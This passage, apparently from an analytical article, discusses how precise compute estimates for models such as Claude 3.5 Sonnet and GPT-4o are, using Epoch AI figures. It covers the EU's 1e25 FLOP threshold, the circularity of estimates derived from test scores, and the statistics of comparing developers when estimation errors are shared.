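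For legal thresholds, how much weight an insider figure should get depends on how close the model is to the threshold. The combined estimate for Sonnet implies a 93 percent chance that its training compute exceeded the European Union's threshold of 1e25 FLOP, compared with 79 percent from the remark alone and 90 percent from the test scores alone. A model with an estimate of 1.1e25 FLOP, such as Mistral Large, would be much harder to classify. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates are above the threshold, and another 22 that it believes are below but can't confidently rule out.

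Studies of how test scores depend on compute can't use compute estimates derived from test scores, and Epoch AI tells users of its database to exclude them. The combined figure for Sonnet has the same problem, since 43 percent of its weight comes from test scores. Even an imprecise insider figure is especially valuable for such studies because it doesn't depend on the scores.

The errors matter most when comparing rival developers. Epoch AI estimates from test scores that GPT-4o took 3.8e25 FLOP to train and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6e25. If the errors in these estimates are independent, there is a 52 percent chance that OpenAI used more compute. Two models' estimates would have to differ by a factor of 10 for us to be 95 percent sure which used more. With an equally good insider figure for each model, a factor of about 4.5 would be enough.

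Shared errors help here because an error that raises both estimates by the same factor cancels out of their ratio. Epoch AI used the same curves for both models, so the errors are probably partly shared. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the estimates would still have to differ by a factor of about 5.
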